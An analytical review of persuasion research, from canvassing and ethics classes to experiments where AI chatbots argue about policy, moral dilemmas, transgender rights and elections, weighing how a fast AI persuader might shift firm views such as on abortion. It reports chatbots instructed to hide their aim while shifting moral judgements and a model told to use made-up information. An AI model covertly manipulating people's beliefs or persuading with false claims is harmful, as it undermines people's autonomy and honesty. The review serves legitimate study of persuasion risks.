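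Evidence on moral reframing from other subjects is mixed. In three experiments with 3,455 people, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues matched messages about climate change to each reader's most important moral value and found modest gains. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion, which limits what a persuader can gain from tailoring. Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) found that moral arguments about new technologies made people less willing to compromise. This effect may be weaker for abortion, which many people on both sides already see as a moral question.

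Both abortion trials tried to move people towards abortion rights, so neither shows how hard it would be to persuade the man. Kalla says that conservative groups could use deep canvassing too, but mostly left-leaning ones have taken it up. SBA Pro-Life America, which opposes abortion, canvassed widely in 2024 and said it was seeing votes change on the spot, but it had no comparison group to support that claim. It was also seeking out "persuadable and low propensity pro-life voters", many of whom presumably agreed with it already.

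### An ethics class and what students ate afterwards

A university teacher has an hour with students who came to listen, while a canvasser has only ten minutes with a voter who was doing something else. In a 2020 study, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer used university classes to test whether philosophical argument changes what people do.

They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read a philosophy article on their topic, could watch a related video, and then spent 50 minutes discussing it in a group. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that it is unethical to eat the meat of factory-farmed animals, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

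The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. Students are unlikely to have changed what they bought just to please their teacher, though they might have answered a questionnaire with that in mind.

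The same three philosophers ran a follow-up study with 730 students, who all read an argument for vegetarianism and discussed it. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and meat again became less common in their meals, but not in those of students who had not taken the class. Half of the students also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The film made no detectable difference to their stated opinions, although it may have influenced what they bought. This suggests that the reading and discussion were enough to change opinions without the film.

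These effects are larger than those of most doorstep conversations, and they are evidence that argument can sometimes change moral opinions. But few students had ever needed to defend a view on eating meat, or on the story of Julie and Mark. The statement about factory farming is also milder than "eating meat is wrong", yet more than half of the students in the first study who had read and discussed the case against factory farming did not agree with it. Many students in a class on abortion would have held a firm view for years, and the meat experiments are a poor guide to how they would respond.

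### People who don't open the door

The canvassing trials measured opinions only among people who had agreed to take a survey and then answered the door. In Miami, fewer than 3% of the voters who received a letter took the first survey, and canvassers reached about a quarter of those who did. In Los Angeles, 57% of the people the canvassers reached had voted in 2014, compared with 38% of everyone who received a letter. People who ignore both the letter and the canvasser may be harder to persuade, or they may be busy.

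The Los Angeles trial's results fairly include people who cut the conversation short, because canvassers recorded each person as reached before raising the subject.

By the end of August 2024, canvassers for Down Home North Carolina, a progressive group, had knocked on 114,000 doors to talk about abortion and that year's election. They had held just over 14,500 conversations, about one for every eight doors. One canvasser, Melanie Mitchell, had knocked on more than 3,000 doors in about four months. Some people called the police, and she says one man tried to run her over. She estimates that she changed the views of about 20 people.

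The woman and the man in the thought experiment are already at their keyboards, so the fast persuader doesn't have to get them to start a conversation, but it does have to keep them in it. Someone who would never have answered the door to Mitchell might also be the first to close the chat window.

### What speed could add

Much of a deep canvass is spent listening. If a woman needs three minutes to describe her sister's miscarriage, a canvasser who thinks a thousand times faster than she does still has to wait three minutes, because interrupting her would defeat the purpose of the conversation.

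A faster persuader may not earn trust any faster, either. A voter can see that a volunteer at the door has given up a Saturday to talk to strangers, and may listen more readily because of it. A machine that replies in half a second shows no such effort. But some people may find it easier to tell an embarrassing story to a machine that cannot repeat it to their neighbours. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, found that chatbot conversations on transgender rights raised support at first, but that much of the gain had disappeared a week later.

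The fast persuader has never had an abortion, and the version that is not allowed to lie cannot claim to have had one. This may matter less than it seems, since Kalla told KFF Health News that stories about a friend or relative work about as well as the canvasser's own. An agent that had read thousands of true accounts could pick the one closest to the listener's life. It could also prepare a question like Mahoney's about exceptions while the listener was still typing. Intelligence and knowledge would help with both tasks, and speed would help it search the accounts. But canvassers in Los Angeles showed a video of a woman telling the true story of her own abortion, and it had no effect.

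Speed would mainly help a persuader reach more people. At Down Home's cost of about $4.20 per knock, a completed conversation costs roughly $33, and a canvasser can hold only one at a time. A fast agent could hold thousands at once. In a 2020 telephone trial, canvassers exchanged stories with voters and gave their reasons for supporting Joe Biden, which produced 3.1 new supporters per 100 completed calls. At that rate, a million completed calls would gain an agent 31,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, though about 97 of every 100 calls would add no supporters.

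## Experiments that pit AI against expert persuaders and vary its speed

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are probably the closest anyone has come to running the thought experiment. The researchers had AI systems and skilled people try to persuade the same kind of listener through text alone. In one experiment, they slowed the AI to a human pace, which makes it possible to test whether speed helps within a single conversation.

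### Debaters, canvassers and AI

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the team collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees, whom it recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first three of its four experiments concerned ten UK policy issues and went like this:

1. The persuadee rates her agreement with three statements about an issue from 0 to 100, and the researchers average her answers.
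2. Software pairs her at random with a person or an AI that argues for a set position, or with an AI that chats about something non-political. People who get the non-political chat form the control group.
3. The two take turns for up to ten rounds. Nobody tells her whether her partner is human, and she may leave after the second round.
4. She rates the same statements again.

The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information. The human persuaders included ordinary Prolific users, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers.

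The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each and competed for bonuses of £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 pp in an analysis that pools the experiments, and by 6.0 pp in the debaters' own experiment. The team then gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 pp. Coaching may have narrowed the gap, but the 6.0 and 4.1 pp figures come from separate experiments, so something else could explain the difference.

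The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, and all of them received the issues a week early. They moved people by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved people by 5.9 points more.

The chat software put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They could not paste prepared text or type while waiting for an answer, and a professional who works online would normally do both. The team banned pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, but it accepts that the ban may have slowed people down.

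### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to send each short reply, while the AI sent its much longer ones in less than a second. The second experiment added a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' reply length and pace, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds.

The delay was easy to arrange, because the software could wait before showing each reply. It varied the wait at random around the target. Length was harder, since the models often wrote too much or too little even with a clear instruction. The team therefore changed the instruction every day, using this formula:

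next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the AI's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already collected. If the AI had averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. Its final average was 55 words, although a single reply could be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

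| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before reply | Persuasive effect compared with full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 pp |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 pp |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When the AI was slowed, it lost its entire lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference is 0.0 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a lead of up to about 1.7 points for either side.

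The team changed length and delay together, so the result doesn't show which change removed the AI's lead. If it was the shorter replies, the AI's advantage was mainly that it could write a lot, and a person with a stock of prepared text might match it. If it was the delay, replying quickly may itself help persuade people, perhaps because they lose interest or think of objections during a wait of a minute and a half. Adding two groups, one that gets long replies after 92 seconds and one that gets short replies at once, would separate the two effects.

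The test also did not slow the AI's thinking. The model composed its replies as quickly as ever, and the listener saw them later, so the experiment varied the persuader's typing speed. The tie therefore compares the AI's choice of words with the debaters' when their replies are the same length. At about 55 words a reply, the models of early 2026 were as persuasive as some of the best human debaters, but no more so.

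The tie doesn't establish that intelligence adds little once two persuaders write equally much, because nobody knows whether the slowed AI was more intelligent than the debaters in the ways that matter for persuasion. The 92 seconds were also of little use to it, whereas the fast persuader could spend them planning. The team had told the AI to persuade by giving information, which suits a long reply better than a short one. An AI told to find the listener's main doubt and use all 55 words to address it might have done better. To test intelligence on its own, researchers could keep every reply at 55 words and vary how long the model reasons before it writes.

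The tie is evidence against the idea that a fast persuader would need only a few brilliant sentences. Commercial AI systems know far more facts than any debater, but they could not do this on ordinary policy issues.

### Thirty-seven claims or twelve

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because of its claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it makes in one conversation. An automated system picked out these claims and checked them against the web. The full-speed AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. In a conversation with six replies, that works out at one claim every 48 words for the full-speed AI and one every 27 or so for the slowed AI. The slowed AI made more claims per word but fewer in total because it wrote much less.

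Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the team found that the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, they detected no difference between human and AI persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Persuadees' ratings fit an explanation based on the number of claims. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well understood they felt by only about 7.

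The evidence is still indirect because the researchers did not randomly assign people to hear more or fewer claims. Groups that heard more claims also received longer and usually faster replies.

If the pattern is causal, it gives a rough idea of how much more persuasive a faster AI could be. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 pp, or about 2.6 pp per doubling. In a 14-minute conversation, a person can read at most about 1.9 times as much text as the AI already writes, so even instant typing would add only about 2.4 pp to the AI's average effect of 13.9 pp. An effect of 50 pp would take about 600,000 claims. Ten one-hour conversations at reading speed would hold about 2,900, for a predicted effect of roughly 30 pp. That prediction extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes that the person forgets nothing between conversations.

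There are at least three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive, and the experiments cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little persuasive effect. A long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener. Or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims in it.

The fast persuader's prospects depend a good deal on which of these explanations is right. If a listener only needs the one argument that suits her, a more intelligent persuader could find it without trying 37, so intelligence could replace speed. If people are swayed by the number of arguments, the method should work best on those who have never looked into the question, and less well on the woman who has opposed abortion for twenty years, because she has probably heard long lists of arguments before.

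Human persuaders were no more persuasive in conversations where they said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. They said this of 71% of their conversations, which AI outperformed by 6.0 pp. The team also cites a 2025 experiment by Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat, in which skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

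### Whether the claims have to be true

Accuracy seems to matter little to persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the number of all claims, accurate or not, accounted for 89%. Listeners could hardly tell when they were being given false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 would be perfect).

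This suggests that a fast persuader would lose little if it were not allowed to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues tested lying more directly in their 2025 experiments by telling one model to use made-up information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 percentage points smaller than when it was given the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. But the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how persuasive a model could be if it lied extensively.

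Instructing a model to use more facts made it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that runs out of true facts apparently starts using false ones. The fast persuader would run out later because it knows far more.

These participants had little reason to check what they read, because they were taking a paid survey and believing a false figure about a policy issue would not hurt them. The woman could look up a figure about late abortions overnight, and if it was false, she might stop believing the persuader's true claims as well.

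### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The 2025 experiments were much larger, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, but they did not compare AI with human persuaders. Their size let Hackenburg and colleagues vary many features of the AI persuader and estimate how much each one adds to its persuasiveness.

| Change to the persuader | Gain in persuasive effect |
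|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 pp |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 pp |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 drafts, open-source models | 2.3 pp |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 drafts, commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 pp |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 pp |
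| Training on 9,000 very persuasive past conversations | 0.3 pp, possibly chance |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the difference of 3.5 percentage points between them comes from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text. The team estimates that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less, 3.2 points. A small model that could choose among drafts was also as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which is far bigger. If size stands in for intelligence, a model's training and instructions affect its persuasiveness at least as much as its intelligence does.

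The team tried eight sets of instructions, and the model was most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. Instructions to use moral reframing or deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. This may be unfair to deep canvassing, since an AI has no life of its own to talk about and the conversations averaged only nine minutes. Still, listeners can share their own stories with an AI as well as with a canvasser, and that was not enough here.

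The team used a statistical model to pick out the most persuasive combinations of all these features. They estimated that an AI built for maximum persuasion would have an effect of 15.9 pp overall and 26.5 pp among people who started out opposed. A shift of 26.5 points would move someone who started at 5 to 31.5, which is still opposed. The estimate covers only existing features, so it cannot show what a new kind of persuader might do.

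### Tailoring and style on divisive issues

American experiments on more divisive issues found smaller effects. In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue with 1,862 people about immigration and with 1,819 about whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. It always argued against the person's starting opinion, in one of four ways:

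- a single message with general arguments;
- a single message that used the person's own traits and beliefs;
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a method from counselling in which the AI gives no arguments and draws out the person's own reasons to change.

Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The first three approaches in the list above did about equally well, although the researchers had expected the list to run from least to most persuasive. Motivational interviewing was usually the weakest and had no clear effect on immigration opinions. The experiments could have detected differences of about 2 points, so any benefit from tailoring or conversation was probably smaller than that.

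The result for motivational interviewing fits the claim-density account, because an interviewer who supplies no arguments makes few claims. The result for conversation is harder to reconcile with the 2025 British experiments, where talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message from it. The conversations in Argyle and colleagues' study lasted a few minutes or less, which may have left the AI too little time to use what people told it.

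They also tailored their messages to fairly ordinary facts about people, such as demographic group and politics. They suggest that some details that are harder to get might help more. The fast persuader could learn these by asking, for example, whether the woman has ever helped a friend through an unwanted pregnancy.

Opinions on an issue could also change without changing how the two sides felt about each other. People who softened their views on immigration did not come to see their opponents as more reasonable. This is mildly encouraging for a persuader, since it suggests that the woman could change her view of a policy without first liking the people who hold it. But it also means that she would still see them as opponents, and joining them would be as hard for her as before.

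Newer models may do better on American issues too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Advertisements are a weak standard of comparison, however, because campaign contact and advertising barely change how people vote in American general elections.

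### How many opponents changed sides

The 2026 experiments also show how many people changed sides, which average effects do not. Among participants who began opposed to the position, 48% ended in support of it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. Since the software assigned partners at random, the AI converted roughly 14 to 24 more of every 100 opponents than the human persuaders did.

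These numbers are large for a 14-minute chat, but they are easier to achieve than they sound because "opposed" includes everyone below the midpoint. If each person had moved by the AI's average of 13.9 points, only the opponents who started above 36 would have changed sides. Opponents probably moved further than the average person, as they did in the 2025 experiments, but many of those who changed sides may still have started with mild opinions. A persuader that fails with 52 of every 100 opponents is also far from reliable, even on issues that are central to few people's lives.

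Changing a rating is also easier than acting on a new opinion. In the fourth experiment, the team gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

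In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published in a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the team overstates this result, since people may treat fractions of a pound quite differently from a real donation. The criticism seems fair. The donors also did not need to change a moral opinion, because hardly anyone thinks it wrong to help children. The experiment shows that the AI can get people to do a little more of something they already approve of, which is much less than getting someone to vote against a cause she has supported for years.

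### Ten months later

In September 2026, the team wrote to its persuadees again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same statements. About ten months had passed for most of them, but only five months for some.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Effect of human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp, possibly chance |

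About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the same share applied to the newer models, their 12.9 pp effect would have shrunk to about 5 pp within the first month and more slowly after that. When people got another £1 about four and a half months after the conversation, the researchers found no sign that those who had talked to the AI still gave more than the control group.

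An average change of 1.9 percentage points is too small for many people to have been lastingly converted. Even if the whole change came from people who moved from 40 to 60 and stayed there, they would make up only about one in ten participants.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention and telling researchers what they want to hear do not easily explain an effect that persists for months. This is a good argument about the 1.9 pp, but it applies much less to the 11 pp that faded, some of which may have been politeness from the start. The rest could have faded because people forgot the claims or heard the other side from friends and newspapers.

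The team had not registered the follow-up in advance, but return rates were similar after AI and human conversations, and the AI's lead remained in checks that accounted for who had dropped out. The team had also wondered whether opinions formed under a rapid stream of text might fade faster than those formed in a slower exchange, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

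Participants in the follow-up had had only one or a few conversations about an issue, many months earlier, but a fast persuader could return every week. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether each conversation only restores what has faded. That matters more to the thought experiment than whether the immediate effect is a point or two larger. If each conversation adds 13 points and most of that fades before the next one, the persuader has to keep talking just to maintain the effect.

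### From policy issues to abortion

The biggest reason to doubt that these results apply to the woman and the man is how the issues were chosen. The debaters voted on which ones to use, and people trying to persuade will naturally pick positions they can argue well. In the first part of the 2025 experiments, the researchers chose ten issues with moderate public support, so that ratings had room to move. Both choices made sense for comparing persuaders, but they favour questions on which many people have no settled view and a few good facts might be new to them.

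The experiments also used willing listeners, who had signed up for paid surveys at about £12 an hour. Many came back for several sessions, and only about 5% of those who met a partner failed to give a final rating. They had agreed to hear someone out before the conversation started, whereas the fast persuader would have to earn that willingness from the woman. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks it may be harder to turn such persuasive ability into influence in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, but AI could outperform human persuaders even if both had only small effects.

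Opinions about abortion may be harder to change than opinions on the policy issues in the British experiments. Conversations in the Los Angeles canvassing trial had no measurable effect on opinions about abortion, while the British canvassers moved people by 6.9 percentage points on policy issues in typed conversations. Timing probably explains part of this difference, since the Los Angeles team measured opinions a week later and the British team measured them immediately. The effects of human persuaders in the British experiments had nearly disappeared after ten months, and some of that loss may have occurred in the first week.

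The AI's method may also work poorly on abortion, because it persuades by supplying many facts, and the main philosophical arguments about abortion hardly depend on facts. Thirty-seven accurate claims about clinics, complications and other countries' laws might change the woman's view of a ban without changing her moral view of abortion.

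## Experiments in which AI argues about moral and identity-linked beliefs

Some researchers have had AI argue about moral questions, or about beliefs that tie people to a party or a cause, on topics ranging from favouritism at work to support for Donald Trump. The milder topics are much less contentious than abortion, but together the experiments give some idea of how an AI's influence changes as opinions become firmer.

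### Everyday wrongs

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating an act, each participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Participants spoke aloud, and the chatbot, which ran on the Chinese language model Doubao, replied in writing.

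In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. It had instructions to appear neutral, hide its aim and rely mostly on questions and comparisons. To make someone more lenient, for example, it might ask what pressure the manager was under or whether the harm was reversible. In the other four rounds, a different chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

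Twenty-six people had conversations in both directions and returned two weeks later. These were their average ratings:

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chat about something unrelated | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the immediate changes were about 5 points towards leniency and 16 towards strictness, which is a large change for five minutes of conversation. However, neither average crossed the original scale's midpoint of 5, so the typical participant judged the act less harshly or more harshly without changing sides.

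These numbers are hard to interpret because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, even when their opinions stay the same. Someone who would usually give an act a 4 may give it a 3 once, and will probably give a higher number next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it would have moved some ratings in the chatbot's direction without any persuasion. The steady average in the control rounds doesn't rule this out, because those rounds mixed high and low first ratings, whose movements would largely cancel out.

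Teng and colleagues respond by separating the control rounds where the first rating was above 5 from those where it was below 5. Ratings in neither group changed right after the chat, while the ratings the chatbot had tried to change did. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, although participants had given their first ratings only minutes earlier and may have repeated them from memory in the control rounds.

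The two-week results are less convincing. By then, control ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen, although no chatbot had argued about those acts. The team notes that the other ratings kept their new level over the same two weeks. But the team tests the two halves of the period separately, whereas measuring a lasting effect would require comparing the whole change from first rating to last with the same change in matching control rounds. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but the claim that it grew stronger is doubtful because part of the later movement would probably have happened anyway.

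The control chats also gave participants no reason to think about the acts. Thinking for five minutes about the manager's behaviour might have changed some ratings even if the chatbot had not argued for either side.

The team also deliberately chose opinions that people did not hold firmly. It had tested 80 acts on other volunteers and picked eight that drew middling ratings and middling confidence. Average confidence in the ratings ran from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. The woman in the thought experiment would presumably put her confidence about abortion close to 9.

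The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the acts. People can think an act less wrong and still want the same penalty.

Because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and like it anyway. It would have been better to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

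### Rules, outcomes and a question about abortion

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change the principles behind people's judgements. One version of GPT-4o argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, and another argued from utilitarianism. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two AIs before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. They averaged about 49 exchanges with the AI, far more than people have in most persuasion experiments.

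All the dilemmas describe a harmful act. In ten of them the act would do more good than harm, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten it would do too little good to justify the harm, so both principles condemn it. From the share of acts a person rejects in each set, the researchers calculate two scores. In its usual form, the method works like this:

utilitarian score = share rejected when the act does little good − share rejected when it does much good

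deontological score = share rejected when the act does much good ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that do little good and five of the ten that do much good has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. A perfect utilitarian would have a utilitarian score of 1, and the formula for the deontological score would then divide by zero, so the team had to exclude such people.

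Scores are standardised, so a difference of 1 is roughly the typical gap between one person and the average. The deontological AI raised its listeners' deontological score from −0.23 to 0.60, and the score was still 0.37 two weeks later. The utilitarian AI raised its listeners' utilitarian score from −0.24 to 0.60, and the score was 0.44 two weeks later.

This first study assigned people to the two AIs at random, so we can use it to measure how far the groups moved apart. Right after the conversations, the gap was 0.88 on the deontological score and 1.00 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the deontological gap was 0.50, more than half its original size, and the utilitarian gap was 0.83, about four-fifths of its original size. The study had no group that judged the dilemmas again without an AI, so we can't tell how far either AI moved people compared with no conversation.

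The change was unusually durable, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time and may have remembered the verdicts they had reached with the AI. Giving them new dilemmas after two weeks would have been a harder test of whether they had adopted a principle or only particular answers.

The second study by Lyu and colleagues, with 274 Americans, did include a group that had no AI. After the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 proposed laws from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including one that would give pregnant people full freedom of choice over abortion. The AIs had not tried to persuade anyone about the laws, so any effect on the ratings would have to come from the change in people's moral principles.

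For the deontological AI, the team reports an "indirect effect" of −0.52 on support for the abortion law, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This figure multiplies how much the AI raised people's deontological scores by how much less people with higher scores support the law. The first is measured well because of random assignment, but the second is only a correlation, so the product isn't necessarily a persuasive effect. Devout people, for example, may tend both to reject harmful acts in dilemmas and to oppose abortion, in which case raising someone's score through conversation would not have to make them more opposed to abortion. The main paper doesn't give the simpler and more useful figure, the difference in average support for the law between those who had talked to the AI and those who had not.

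The results for the other laws are a further reason for caution. Through the same route, the deontological AI also lowered support for compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions, euthanasia and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues suggest that thinking in terms of rules makes people wary of endorsing any new law that might do wrong. If so, a proposal to ban abortion might also have lost support, and the abortion result would be weak evidence of which side of the debate people had moved towards. The team found no clear indirect effect of the utilitarian AI on support for any of the laws.

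### Meat and kidneys

Most of the dilemmas are situations that people will never face, but nearly everyone has to decide whether to eat meat. In Karakaş and Jaeger's (2024) *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, 101 people had a brief, open-ended conversation with ChatGPT about eating meat and afterwards reported a weaker commitment to it. Giving up meat means changing habits and perhaps family meals, so an opinion about it causes some of the same social difficulties as an opinion about abortion. But people can report a weaker commitment without eating less meat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer used a stricter test when they collected restaurant receipts after their ethics classes.

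In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue about legal kidney markets and free trade. The model used utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative arguments, and Sheen measured attitudes immediately and again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. All four kinds of argument changed attitudes at first. After seven weeks, only the narrative arguments still had a detectable effect, but when Sheen combined all four kinds, some change remained at eighteen weeks.

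Sheen found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between the types, so this is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer than those of arguments. One type can pass a statistical threshold while another just misses it, even if their effects are nearly the same size. The eighteen-week result is more interesting, because GPT-3.5 is a weak model by current standards and few follow-ups in this field run longer than a month.

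Attitudes tended to change more among people who vividly remembered talking to the AI, but not among those who accurately remembered its argument. When Fleischer's canvassers telephoned voters months later, the voters had likewise forgotten his story but remembered the conversation. If lasting change works this way, a persuader that holds a memorable conversation may do better than one that fills the screen with claims. But people could also remember a conversation because it changed their minds.

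Selling kidneys is a moral issue because many people feel it is wrong, but few have held an opinion about it for twenty years, and hardly anyone would lose a friend by changing their mind.

### Transgender rights

More Americans have taken sides on transgender rights. In November 2024, Crabtree and colleagues randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o or to no conversation. Before each conversation, they gave the AI the person's answers to a questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). They instructed it to argue for transgender rights in terms of the concerns that mattered most to that person.

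These are the team's estimates after adjusting for differences between the groups and for people who dropped out:

| | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 points | 1.7 points, possibly chance |
| Support for equal rights and protections | 0.09 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations, possibly chance |
| Willingness to act, such as by signing a petition | 0.23 standard deviations | 0.04 standard deviations, possibly chance |

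Opinions about rights, which come closest to an opinion about abortion, moved very little. Taking one standard deviation as 30 points, the change was just under 3 points out of 100. This was the only estimate that did not shrink within a week, but more than half the participants had dropped out by then, so the data are consistent with the effect having vanished or doubled. It is clearer that the effects on warmth and willingness to act faded.

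Many people also left during the conversation. About 12% of those assigned to talk to the AI dropped out before the first set of final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the people who most disliked transgender rights left first, those who stayed would look more supportive even if the AI had persuaded nobody. In the team's worst-case calculation, only the effect on willingness to act stayed above zero, while the effects on warmth and on opinions about rights could have been slightly negative. The worst case is unlikely, but the strict test of the fast persuader avoids the problem by counting everyone who leaves as a failure.

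The AI was not very good at matching its arguments to its listeners. It gave fairness the most weight in about nine out of ten conversations, and it used both of a person's main concerns in only 36% of conversations. People warmed by about 5 points more when it used both than when it used neither. The researchers didn't vary the match at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the difference. A week later, the match did not predict any further change.

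People who cared more about purity, loyalty and authority changed their opinions about rights less than others did. An argument about fairness to pregnant women might similarly fail to address the concerns of someone who opposes abortion because she thinks life is sacred. A more perceptive persuader could avoid that mistake, so conversation could have larger effects than the small ones in this experiment. Still, the canvassers in Maine also tailored their appeals to each voter, and their results were inconclusive.

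### Voters and conspiracy believers

In the United States, support for a presidential candidate is often a large part of a person's identity, though it is not itself a moral opinion. Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Brewminate, a news and history website, reports that a roughly six-minute conversation moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters a little over two points towards Trump. Chatbots that argued for the candidate a person already preferred strengthened that preference.

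The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain says the effects were weaker in the United States than in the other countries. This could be because a strong tie to identity protects an opinion. But Americans had also heard about Trump for a decade, so the chatbot may have had little new to tell them. Both explanations would apply to abortion. The difference matters because a more knowledgeable persuader could find new things to say but could not replace the woman's friends.

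According to the expert comment, participants had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment, and nobody measured how they voted. Argyle and colleagues, whose AI argued with Americans about immigration and schools, did find that people became more willing to support candidates who shared the AI's view, though this was only a stated intention.

The evidence on conspiracy theories is more favorable to the persuader. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, tailoring its case to each person. Belief in the theories fell, and the effect lasted for weeks. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs met a need, such as for certainty or belonging, that evidence could not satisfy.

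In *Human-AI dialogue research*, Rand, Pennycook and Costello list several later studies by their team. Judging by the titles, conversations with AI also reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human, and when the theory concerned an event that was still unfolding. Repeated success makes a fluke less likely, though replication by independent researchers would be stronger evidence.

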